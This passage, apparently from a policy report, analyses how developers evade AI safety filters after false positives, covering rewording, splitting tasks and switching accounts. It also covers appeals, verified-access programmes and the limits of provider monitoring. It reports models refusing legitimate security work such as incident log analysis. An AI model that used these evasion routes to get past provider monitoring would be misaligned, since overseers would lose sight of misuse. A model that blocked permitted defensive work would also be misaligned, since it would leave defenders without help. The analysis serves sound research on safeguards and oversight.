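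### Coded vocabulary on social media

Some creators on social media change their wording before anything has been flagged. They replace words for sex, death or sexual orientation with invented spellings or substitutes, a practice known as algospeak. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators about algospeak in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*. The creators mostly tried to anticipate how TikTok's system would classify a video, and used coded words to avoid removals they considered unjustified.

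The interviewees complained that moderation ignored context, seemed random and treated marginalised groups unfairly. They couldn't see how the system worked, so some may have been avoiding words that TikTok would have allowed. Nineteen interviews also can't show how common the practice is. But the interviewees did describe disguising subjects they believed were legitimate.

The creators wanted their audience to find the videos, so their coded words had to be easy to understand. A substitute that everyone knows is also easy for the platform to detect, which limits how long it works. Steen and colleagues call for moderation that takes more account of context, but they did not test in their interviews whether that would lead creators to use the ordinary words again.

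A study that begins when someone is flagged would miss these creators and any developer who follows a Codex guide and removes security terms before sending a first prompt.

### Security rules that get in the way of work

Employees who bypass their company's security rules are closer to API customers, because the company knows who they are and can punish them. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow the rules. They concluded that people weigh the effort of complying against its benefits and will put up with only a limited amount of effort for their employer. Once they reach that limit, they may ignore even a reasonable new rule.

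A mistaken moderation flag could use up goodwill in the same way. This fits OpenAI's experience with Codex, where users who faced too many approval requests switched to an unrestricted mode.

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews at a large multinational. Some employees cared about security but thought they couldn't follow the official policy and still do their jobs, so they devised their own protections, usually without the security department's knowledge.

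These rules applied to everyone and often worked as written, so they weren't strictly false positives. But employees had honest reasons for working around them, and the organisation could no longer see what they were doing. The researchers advise companies to study the workarounds and design rules that fit the work, instead of trying to eliminate the workarounds. That advice is based on interviews, and neither study compared workarounds before and after a rule changed.

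### What carries over to API customers

Honest organisations disguised or split their emails when filters wrongly blocked them and appeals were slow. API customers would probably do the same, especially since workplace studies found honest workarounds even among people who could lose their jobs. But the email cases can't be used to estimate how often API customers would do it, because a newsletter publisher in 2002 had no contract with most of the filters' operators and could publish its method openly, while an API customer has agreed not to bypass the provider's safeguards and can lose the account for trying.

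Misspelled words worked in email because human readers understood them and the filters didn't. A developer's request goes to a language model, and the safety classifier also responds to meaning, so a misspelling is less likely to be understood by the model but missed by the classifier. Developers who want to hide something therefore have more reason to leave out the purpose or split the task. Splitting was the most common technique among the Roblox players studied, but an API customer's pieces normally arrive under one paying account, where the provider can connect them if it keeps the records.

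That account gives AI providers a sender identity, which email lacked for decades, but turning identity into a useful reputation is harder. Gmail can ask millions of recipients whether a message was spam and use their answers to correct its classifier. An API request has no outside recipient to vouch for it. If a provider builds a customer's reputation from its own flags, a security firm with many false positives will get a bad record for honest work and may then face more checks.

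Spam filtering and AI moderation also differ in which error is worse. Dalvi and colleagues treated one lost legitimate message as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as one missed spam, because a stray advertisement does little harm. With that weighting, it makes sense to let a trusted sender's odd message through. Anthropic set Fable 5's safety margin on the assumption that missing a dangerous request is worse than blocking a legitimate one, since a single answer could help someone build a weapon. A good record lowers the chance that a customer is dangerous, but not the harm if that judgement is wrong. Reputation could therefore spare a firm most of the mistaken blocks on debugging and log analysis, while a biologist with an equally good record might still be blocked from the most dangerous subjects.

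## Appeals and verified access as alternatives to evasion

A developer whose request is wrongly blocked can appeal the block instead of disguising the request. A developer who expects many such blocks can apply for verified access, under which the provider loosens its filters for people who prove their identity and describe their work. Both options give the provider more accurate information than an evasive prompt would. How many developers use them probably depends on how soon they get an answer and whether it lets them finish the task.

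### Reporting one block

After a single wrong flag, a developer can usually report the mistake but can't get a ruling on it. Reports, such as those sent through Codex's feedback command, may improve the filter later, but they don't unblock the current task. A developer with a deadline may therefore report the original prompt and then send a disguised version. A provider that receives many reports can't assume that its customers are reporting flags instead of evading them.

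OpenAI offers more help to customers who already have verified access for security work. If a filter unexpectedly blocks a clearly defensive request, OpenAI invites them to contact support with the exact error, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task. It also tells them to leave out secrets, exploit targets and other companies' confidential data unless OpenAI asks for them. Omitting these details protects the customer's clients, but support staff may lack the information that would show the request was harmless.

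Microsoft and Google let developers adjust some filters themselves. Google's Gemini API has settings for categories such as harassment and hate speech, much like Azure's. Changing a setting is faster than an appeal and conceals nothing. But it does little for a security firm on Azure, because hacking isn't one of Azure's four categories. Azure customers who need more than the settings allow have to apply to Microsoft, which can refuse them for reasons unrelated to their prompts, as Bell's startup found.

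### Appealing a suspension

Customers have a more formal route when a provider acts against the whole account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in with the banned account and fill in an appeal form. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold for unusual activity can request a review from the same screen. Customers who dispute a warning have to send an email. API customers may have to explain a pattern of requests across the whole account, and they may not know which requests caused the warning. Anthropic also says its replies are slower than usual after a recent launch.

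Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of bans, appeals and reversals for the first half of 2026. Anthropic also published these counts for the second halves of 2024 and 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
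| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received 35,000 appeals and banned 690,000 accounts. Appeals have stayed at about 3% to 5% of bans, even though bans rose nearly eightfold between late 2025 and early 2026. Reversals rose about 25-fold over the same period. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them.

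The reversal rate doesn't show how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 reversals in early 2026 were 0.4% of all bans, but most banned users never appealed. If Anthropic had wrongly banned those users as often as the ones who appealed, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

These figures also combine different kinds of cases. Anthropic bans some accounts for reasons unrelated to the content of prompts, such as signing up from an unsupported country, and it doesn't count API customers separately from chat app users. It gives no waiting times and no figures for complaints about single blocks. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) doesn't supply the missing figures, since it covers only some features of Claude.ai. A developer therefore can't use the 10.6% to estimate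 the chance of overturning a mistaken flag on an API request.

An appeal against a suspension also comes too late to serve as an alternative to rewording prompts, because by then the customer has already decided how to respond to the original blocks. But a developer who doubts that a mistaken suspension would be easy to reverse has a stronger reason to avoid flags, either by dropping sensitive work or by writing vaguer prompts from the start.

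### How a security firm gets verified

Unlike most appeals, verified access applies to future requests. Anthropic's programme for security work began in April 2026 with one tier of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on October 6, describes three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
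| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Earlier in October, Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. The newer targets are shorter for defenders and longer for penetration testers. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

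Suppose a small company tests its clients' systems for weaknesses and wants Red Team access through the API. It would go through these steps:

1. An administrator submits one application for the whole organisation, from the account that the company will use. Approval doesn't carry over to its other accounts.
2. The company gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the administrator proves their own identity.
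3. It describes its work and attests to security controls, including background checks, company-controlled devices and a login method that resists phishing.
4. It proves that it does this kind of testing. A recognised accreditation is enough, as is a recent credit for finding a publicly listed vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs to have been registered for at least a year, and must show public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference.
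5. Anthropic reviews the application. If the company qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that tier in the meantime.
6. After approval, the administrator turns the access on for a particular workspace, which is a separate area of the account, and adds only the staff who need it.
7. The company applies again for permission to do client work. Approval under the first application covers only its own code and systems.

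Anthropic aims to answer the second application in about a week. If the two reviews run one after the other and both finish on target, the applicant company waits about three weeks before the programme covers its main business. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but no applicant can correct an application after submitting it.

Approved customers get looser cybersecurity filters on recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models, but the biology filters don't change. Some uses, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain prohibited in every tier.

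### OpenAI's programme and the biology schemes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove they were security defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The lower tier of the programme, now called Daybreak, is Blue, which is open to individuals, while Red is for approved organisations.

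OpenAI restricts its looser filters to particular models more than Anthropic does. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra, which keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. A verified individual must therefore choose between fewer refusals on an older model and the usual refusals on the newest ones. If the older model does the job, the individual has little to gain from rewording prompts for a newer one.

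OpenAI also leaves the looser filters off by default. An administrator must enable them for a project or user, and in recent models the developer must then turn them on for the request. Turning them on shows OpenAI that the developer considers the request security work, much as a statement of authorisation in the prompt would. The setting is less likely to backfire than such a statement because OpenAI has already verified the customer's identity.

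When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August 2026, it kept blocking professional research but promised researchers a trusted route to its best models. It has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says gives life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards "more permissive for biology-related work". Like the cybersecurity programme, it relies on who the customer is to distinguish between kinds of work that look alike in a prompt.

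OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, the authority to apply on its behalf, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. A reviewer can check whether the purpose fits, so a hospital that says it studies infections is easier to believe than an anonymous prompt with the same claim. A biologist with no institution would have trouble meeting these conditions, even if the work were harmless.

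### Records in return for fewer blocks

Customers also have to let the provider keep records of how they use the looser filters. Anthropic requires participants in its cybersecurity programme to accept data retention, with some exceptions, so that it can monitor for misuse. Anthropic's policy for its most capable models is to delete the data after 30 days unless the law requires longer retention or an automated safety system has flagged the data. A false positive could therefore lead Anthropic to keep an honest customer's request for longer. Anthropic calls such cases rare, but they may be more common for a firm whose normal work resembles an attack.

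Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the 30-day rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". In August 2026, OpenAI previewed safety checks that don't require it to store data from eligible business and API customers.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because Anthropic's requirement to store proprietary data would conflict with privacy rules. Verifying these firms' identities would not have resolved that conflict.

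Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the logs in its own cloud storage while Anthropic runs the detection system. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the security chief at Wells Fargo said this arrangement let the bank meet its obligations to customers and regulators. Anthropic planned a gradual release in autumn 2026 and offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 while they waited. The exemption also applies in the cybersecurity programme, where an organisation that has it for Fable or Mythos can use all the programme's models without retention for internal work.

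OpenAI approves verified access and zero data retention separately. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier security model, it warned that it might limit uses it couldn't see well, such as zero-retention accounts and access through other companies' platforms. For the newer GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires zero-retention projects to set up Private Safety Processing.

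### Customers who can't use these routes

Companies that put a model inside their own product have the fewest options. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which a company's own staff run Claude and clients receive only the finished work. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers, if the company accepts data retention. It doesn't yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model.

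The crash-log firm from the first example is in that last group, because its users write questions and paste in their own files. It could get verified access for work on its own code and keep its users' requests in a separate workspace with the ordinary filters, but those users would still get the same false positives. OpenAI also limits Daybreak to internal use, though it refers companies with outside users to a partner programme.

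A firm in this position may be tempted to send its users' requests through the workspace that Anthropic approved for internal work. It would be misrepresenting who was using the model, so it would not need to disguise the prompts. Anthropic treats serving customers without approval as a violation of the programme's terms and may remove the firm. Verified access can therefore reduce the disguising of prompts while giving some firms a reason to misrepresent their users.

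Freelance penetration testers also have trouble getting access, because Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve their tiers for offensive work to organisations. Individual bug hunters who work independently can apply only for the lower tier. A tester who set up a company would normally still have to wait a year to qualify as a small firm at Anthropic, unless the company had an accreditation or was credited with a published vulnerability.

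The technical requirements exclude others. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and it doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic's Defense tier will no longer accept API keys, the secret codes that many programs use to identify themselves to a provider. Customers will have to switch to another login system, which may be much more work for a volunteer who maintains open-source software than for a bank.

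Some organisations may fail the review despite doing lawful work. Anthropic said in October that it was more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on the model's abilities or use them for something else. It also considered whether a government could force a company to hand over access. An honest account of the business could therefore count against an applicant, as an honest statement of purpose sometimes does in a prompt.

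### Before and after approval

The security newsletter AppSec Santa describes its author's application to Anthropic's programme in May 2026, before the programme had tiers. The author had asked Claude Code to explain how a piece of malware stole login credentials from programmers' computers. A safety classifier blocked the request, and the message linked to the programme. The author applied at noon, citing published research on the same malware. Anthropic had promised an answer within two business days but approved the application at 3:27 that afternoon.

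The author then asked the same question again and got the full technical explanation. Nothing in the account suggests that the author tried rewording the question to get past the filter. In this case, the honest route worked within an afternoon and gave Anthropic the original request, along with the asker's name and public record.

The before-and-after comparison wasn't controlled. The author reconstructed the question from memory for the article, and nobody sent it from an unapproved account that afternoon to check that the filter would still block it. The author also had an unusually strong application, with a public body of work and a current example. The programme was new and had few members. Malware analysis now falls under the Defense tier, whose two-day target is too slow for some urgent work. In the earlier example, an honest route was better than rewording only if it took about a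 day.

Approval doesn't end false positives. Anthropic tells approved customers to expect some refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. OpenAI also warns that blocks and refusals will continue in Daybreak, for example when a request is too ambiguous to complete safely. Rewriting the request to make it clearer could help in that case.

Other blocks come from faulty settings. A Daybreak customer who leaves out one setting in an API request gets the standard safeguards on some models, and OpenAI's default projects can't use Daybreak at all. At Anthropic, a company that exceeds its limit of Red Team users loses the programme's access in every workspace until it removes the extra users. A developer who doesn't know these rules sees only that a request has failed, and may start changing the prompt when an administrator needs to change a setting.

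Customers can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts after finding a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told the affected people to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. Support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so someone who is wrongly rejected faces much the same difficulty as someone who is wrongly flagged.

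### Would verification reduce rewording?

None of the experiments, interviews or chat logs discussed so far tested whether faster appeals or verified access lead people to reword fewer prompts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programme pages describe how the programmes work but don't compare how often members disguised or split requests before and after joining.

It is still reasonable to think that verified access reduces evasion. Approved customers get fewer false positives, so they have less reason to hide anything. They also have more to lose, because a provider that finds a violation can withdraw the looser filters as well as suspend the account. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model predicts that penalties work best when people have a worthwhile honest option, and verified access provides one for customers who qualify.

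The size of the effect depends on who joins. Suppose that 100 security firms each send 200 harmless requests a week, that a filter blocks 20% of them, and that developers disguise 5% of the blocked requests. That makes 200 disguised requests a week. If 30 firms join a programme that cuts their block rate to 4%, the total falls by about a quarter, to 152.

That calculation assumes that the firms that join are like the others. The developers most willing to give their names and let a provider keep their records may already have been the least likely to disguise a prompt. If all 200 disguised requests came from the 70 firms outside the programme, verification would spare the other 30 firms a lot of trouble without reducing evasion. For the same reason, a provider that found less evasion among verified customers than among unverified ones couldn't conclude that the programme caused the difference.

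Anthropic could get a better estimate by comparing firms it approved early for Red Team access with similar firms still waiting. The waiting firms have also agreed to identify themselves, so the two groups are alike in that respect. If Anthropic approved firms roughly in the order they applied, a difference in how often the two groups disguised blocked requests would probably be due to the approval. The comparison would be less reliable if Anthropic approved well-known firms first, since those firms may also have stricter rules about what their staff can send.

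OpenAI's verification error makes it possible to compare people who lost Daybreak Blue with people who kept it. Those who lost it had already sought access honestly, and then faced the ordinary filters again. If they began disguising requests more often than those who kept access, the return of the blocks would be a likely cause. OpenAI would first have to check that the two groups had behaved alike before the error. The result might not apply to companies that use the API, because the error affected individual accounts.

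## How evasion affects what the provider can see

If some honest developers disguise or split their requests, how much visibility the provider loses depends on what information it has besides the text of a prompt.

### What a provider can draw on

A provider's automated systems can scan each request and the model's answer as they pass through. The provider knows which account sent the request and may know which end user prompted it. If it stores the traffic, it can compare a request with the account's earlier ones, and its staff may be able to read some of the stored text.

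The table shows how long the main services normally store API traffic. The figures come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, OpenAI's and Google's API documentation, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Microsoft's privacy page for Azure doesn't include a number of days, so the Azure row uses an answer that Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, gave a customer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*.

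| Service | What it normally stores | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | All requests and answers | 30 days, or two years if a classifier flags a violation |
| OpenAI API | Monitoring logs, which may include requests, answers and classifier results | 30 days |
| Google's Gemini API | Requests, added context and answers | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Requests, but only after a classifier finds suspicious activity | 90 days |
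| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" such as Claude Fable and GPT Sol | All requests and answers | 30 days |
| Microsoft Azure | Requests and answers, for possible human review | 30 days |

Providers can keep data longer when the law requires it. Anthropic also keeps the classifier's scores for flagged content for up to seven years, so a score can outlast the text it describes by five years. Once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether the flag was a mistake.

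Customers with zero data retention are exempt from most of this storage. For them, OpenAI's older safety checks judged each exchange on its own. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which lets automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn what type of activity the system found and how severe it was, but can't read the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal.

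A provider can also increase its access to a customer's content when it suspects that customer. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention on particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers flag. Microsoft may ask customers exempt from human review to accept it if automated checks find severe or repeated abuse.

Stored records often go unread. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), which applies to organisations that previously had zero retention, employees cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it. Microsoft's reviewers see only content that is flagged or part of a suspicious pattern. A disguised request that passes every automated check will therefore probably stay unread until the provider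 deletes it.

### Rewrites that keep the task in view

When a developer rewrites a blocked prompt to clarify it, the provider can end up better informed than if the false positive had never happened. Suppose a developer pastes in a crash log, gets blocked, and tries again with a note that the log comes from the company's own test server. The provider now has both versions, so it can see what its classifier misjudged and which detail might have prevented the block.

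The provider can't confirm the note from the prompt alone, but it can compare the note with later activity. If a developer claims to be testing the company's own server and then sends files from someone else's, the provider can find the contradiction.

Reporting a false positive can leave the longest-lasting record, because Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback and bug reports for five years, compared with 30 days for an ordinary request.

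Neutral rewording makes a prompt's content and purpose no harder for the provider to see, but several rewordings in a row can resemble the repeated small variations on one prompt that Anthropic looks for.

With either kind of rewrite, the provider can see the filter's mistake only if the developer sends the original prompt first, which someone following a Codex guide may not do.

### When honest developers use disguises too

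The earlier invented example had 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 were harmful, and a filter that wrongly flagged 9,990 harmless ones. Suppose 200 misusers each disguise one request. If nobody else does, every disguised request the provider finds is misuse, so disguise is a strong warning sign.

Now suppose honest developers disguise 30% of the 9,990 wrongly flagged requests. That adds 2,997 harmless cases, so only about 6% of disguised requests are misuse. A reviewer who wants to find all 200 cases of misuse has to read 3,197 requests, about 16 times as many as before. The table shows how the result changes with the share disguised by honest developers.

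| Wrongly flagged requests that developers disguise | Harmless disguised requests | Share of all disguised requests that are misuse |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.4% | 40 | 83% |
| 2% | 200 | 50% |
| 30% | 2,997 | 6% |

Nobody has measured this share for API customers, and 30% is probably high. If it were roughly 2%, the rate of jailbreak-style replies in Kireyev's chat logs, half of the disguised requests in the example would be harmless. However, API customers may behave differently from those chat users.

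A disguised request with a 6% chance of being misuse is still about 60 times as likely to be misuse as a request chosen at random. But in the same example, about 9% of the filter's ordinary flags are correct, so a disguise would be a slightly weaker warning sign than an ordinary flag.

These figures also assume that the provider recognises every disguise. Honest developers have less practice at hiding things, so their attempts may be easier to spot. If the provider noticed 80% of honest developers' disguised requests and 40% of misusers', it would find about 2,398 harmless requests and 80 harmful ones, so only 3% of the disguised requests it found would be misuse.

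When a disguised request avoids a flag, the provider may also keep it for less time or not log it. Anthropic may keep a harmless request for two years if a classifier marks it as a violation, but it normally deletes a disguised version within 30 days if the classifier doesn't flag it. For most Google models on Google Cloud, a request that raises no suspicion may not enter the abuse log.

### When the pieces arrive separately

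Splitting a task leaves each piece visible but makes it harder to see that the pieces belong together. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, according to Axios. Research on AI misuse has found that several requests can add up to harm even when each looks harmless. An honest penetration tester could easily ask the same two questions in one week, so the provider needs to know who is asking as well as how the questions connect.

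The account usually provides that connection, but it is less useful when a firm relays requests from thousands of people without the end-user identifiers that OpenAI recommends. An honest user's vague question and another user's attack then appear to come from the same customer.

When a user switches to a second account, the provider loses the connection between their earlier and later requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House's China committee, writes that Chinese AI developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. Honest customers who switch accounts to escape a faulty filter, as two o1 users did, make the use of extra accounts a less reliable warning sign, just as honest customers who disguise their text make disguised text a less reliable one.

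Evasive prompting can hurt the customers who use it. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's document, describes attackers who used a compromised account or API key against the customer who owned it. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking at multiple requests together. An intruder is easier to notice when records clearly show the customer's normal work. If a firm's engineers have learned to write vaguely about passwords and logins, an intruder's vague requests may look like theirs.

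Some honest work lasts longer than the provider keeps records. A 30-day log never covers all of a three-month security review, even if the developers describe every step openly.

### Why the loss may be small

When developers with legitimate requests evade a filter, the provider arguably loses little information. Rewording a request doesn't remove it from the logs. Developers usually try the plain version first, so under the default rules at Anthropic and OpenAI, the same account's records hold both the blocked original and the reworded version, perhaps minutes apart. An automated system could match the two and recover what the developer wanted.

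Rewording a prompt may not get it past a good classifier either. Campbell and colleagues found that models' refusals depended more on a prompt's meaning than on its keywords, and Anthropic's newer classifiers assess the question and answer together. A disguised request must be clear enough for the model to carry out, so a developer who asks for an exploit under a vague name still receives an exploit, which the provider can recognise in the answer.

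Account history can make up for a weaker text signal. In the 30% example, there are about 15 harmless disguised requests for every harmful one. If a pattern of account activity is 30 times as common among misusers as among honest evaders, a disguised request from an account with that pattern has a 67% chance of being misuse. The calculation is similar to the one that combined a spam filter's result for a message with the sender's reputation.

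Providers have followed attackers through large amounts of traffic. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code for data extortion against targets in several countries. The company tracked the activity as one operation and disrupted it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers further cases between December 2025 and August 2026, all involving Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and says the company disrupted each one. These attackers had far more reason to hide than a developer whose crash log was wrongly flagged.

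The reports include only operations that Anthropic found, so they can't show how many it missed. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos and credits those models' safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. That may well be right, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if an operation had been hidden well enough.

The argument from outputs is strong when the provider needs to know what a customer is making, but weaker when it needs to know why. An exploit written for an authorised test can look the same as one written for an attack. If honest testers stop stating their purpose because doing so seems to cause refusals, the provider still sees the exploit but not the reason for it.

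Account history may also separate honest and malicious evaders less well than in the calculation above, because both groups have many flags and retries on record. If the pattern were only three times as common among misusers, the 67% would fall to about 17%. Providers can distinguish the two groups better among customers whose identity and work they have checked, especially if verified access requires customers to let the provider store records.

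One disguised request from a known customer with stored records probably hides little from the provider. The problem is larger when many honest customers disguise requests, because the provider has to put more effort into each warning sign and will be wrong about it more often.

### Customers who take the work elsewhere

If a customer moves a task to another company's model, the first provider can no longer see the requests for that task. This can also happen when the customer keeps the same model. Microsoft doesn't make Azure customers' prompts available to OpenAI, so if a company moves from OpenAI's own API to Azure, it can use the same model with its requests visible to Microsoft rather than OpenAI.

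When a customer runs a model on its own machines, no provider sees the requests. Companies can do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best evidence that false positives can cause customers to switch to running their own models comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events using leading models through commercial APIs. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

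Hugging Face didn't name the providers. Anthropic's published classes for Fable 5 list log analysis and incident response as benign uses, so blocking them would be a false positive under those classes. The disclosure doesn't mention any attempt to disguise the log, and Hugging Face told the providers about the problem. The providers learned that their filters had blocked a defender, but they couldn't see the work that followed.

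The company also gained privacy, since neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left its systems. That was a welcome side effect, but the blocks came first. Hugging Face wrote that its experience wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised other defenders to have their own model ready before an attack. SANS, which trains security professionals, gives similar advice in a course description. A firm that follows this advice may never send the work to a hosted model, in which case the provider won't have even a blocked request to learn from.

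Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, gave another reason for running a model in-house. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company in the middle of an attack can't risk having its account flagged. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in making this argument, but his company's own switch is also evidence for it.

In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes a similar switch during a security review of OpenWorker, his team's open-source program. Codex mapped possible ways to attack the program and then stopped. Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to continue with a less capable model. The team finished the review with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI therefore had a record of only the first part of the review.

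The incentive models predict that a fallback makes people less likely to look for another route. Ng's team declined the fallback, perhaps because a capable alternative was easy to access. Ng also promotes open models, and the team used its own product to run them, so other developers may find switching harder.

False positives don't seem to explain most use of Chinese open-weight models. The joint House report of November 20, 2026 gives cost, customisation and near-frontier performance as the main reasons American companies adopt them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor), the three companies the House report examines.

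Customer service seldom resembles the work that cybersecurity and biology filters block. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen model for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another customised version to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. A company with that much routine text has an obvious reason to care about price.

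False positives are a more plausible reason in security. In a July wire story, Soni and Singh reported that attackers had fooled models by posing as defenders, which made AI companies wary of loosening safeguards. They also reported that the consequences were helping Chinese open models. Open models have also become better at security work. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the committee says was too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

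Stricter monitoring can drive customers away. In the risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic warned that its 30-day storage rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt one. If customers leave over such a rule, the provider can no longer see what they do, even though it has a fuller view of its remaining customers.

Customers who left are hard to count. The House report calls much of the use of Chinese models "hard to track", partly because companies can download a model once, adapt it and rename it. IANS says Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures reveal little. The committees recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. This would show which model a firm had switched to, but not what the firm asked the model or whether a false positive had prompted the switch.

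A filter can also look more accurate when customers leave. Suppose a provider flags 1,000 security requests a day, 900 of them harmless. If customers move half of the harmless requests to models they run themselves, 450 remain alongside the 100 harmful ones. The share of flags that are correct rises from 10% to 18%, although the classifier hasn't changed. A provider that tracked only this share could mistake the loss of honest security customers for an improvement in its filter.
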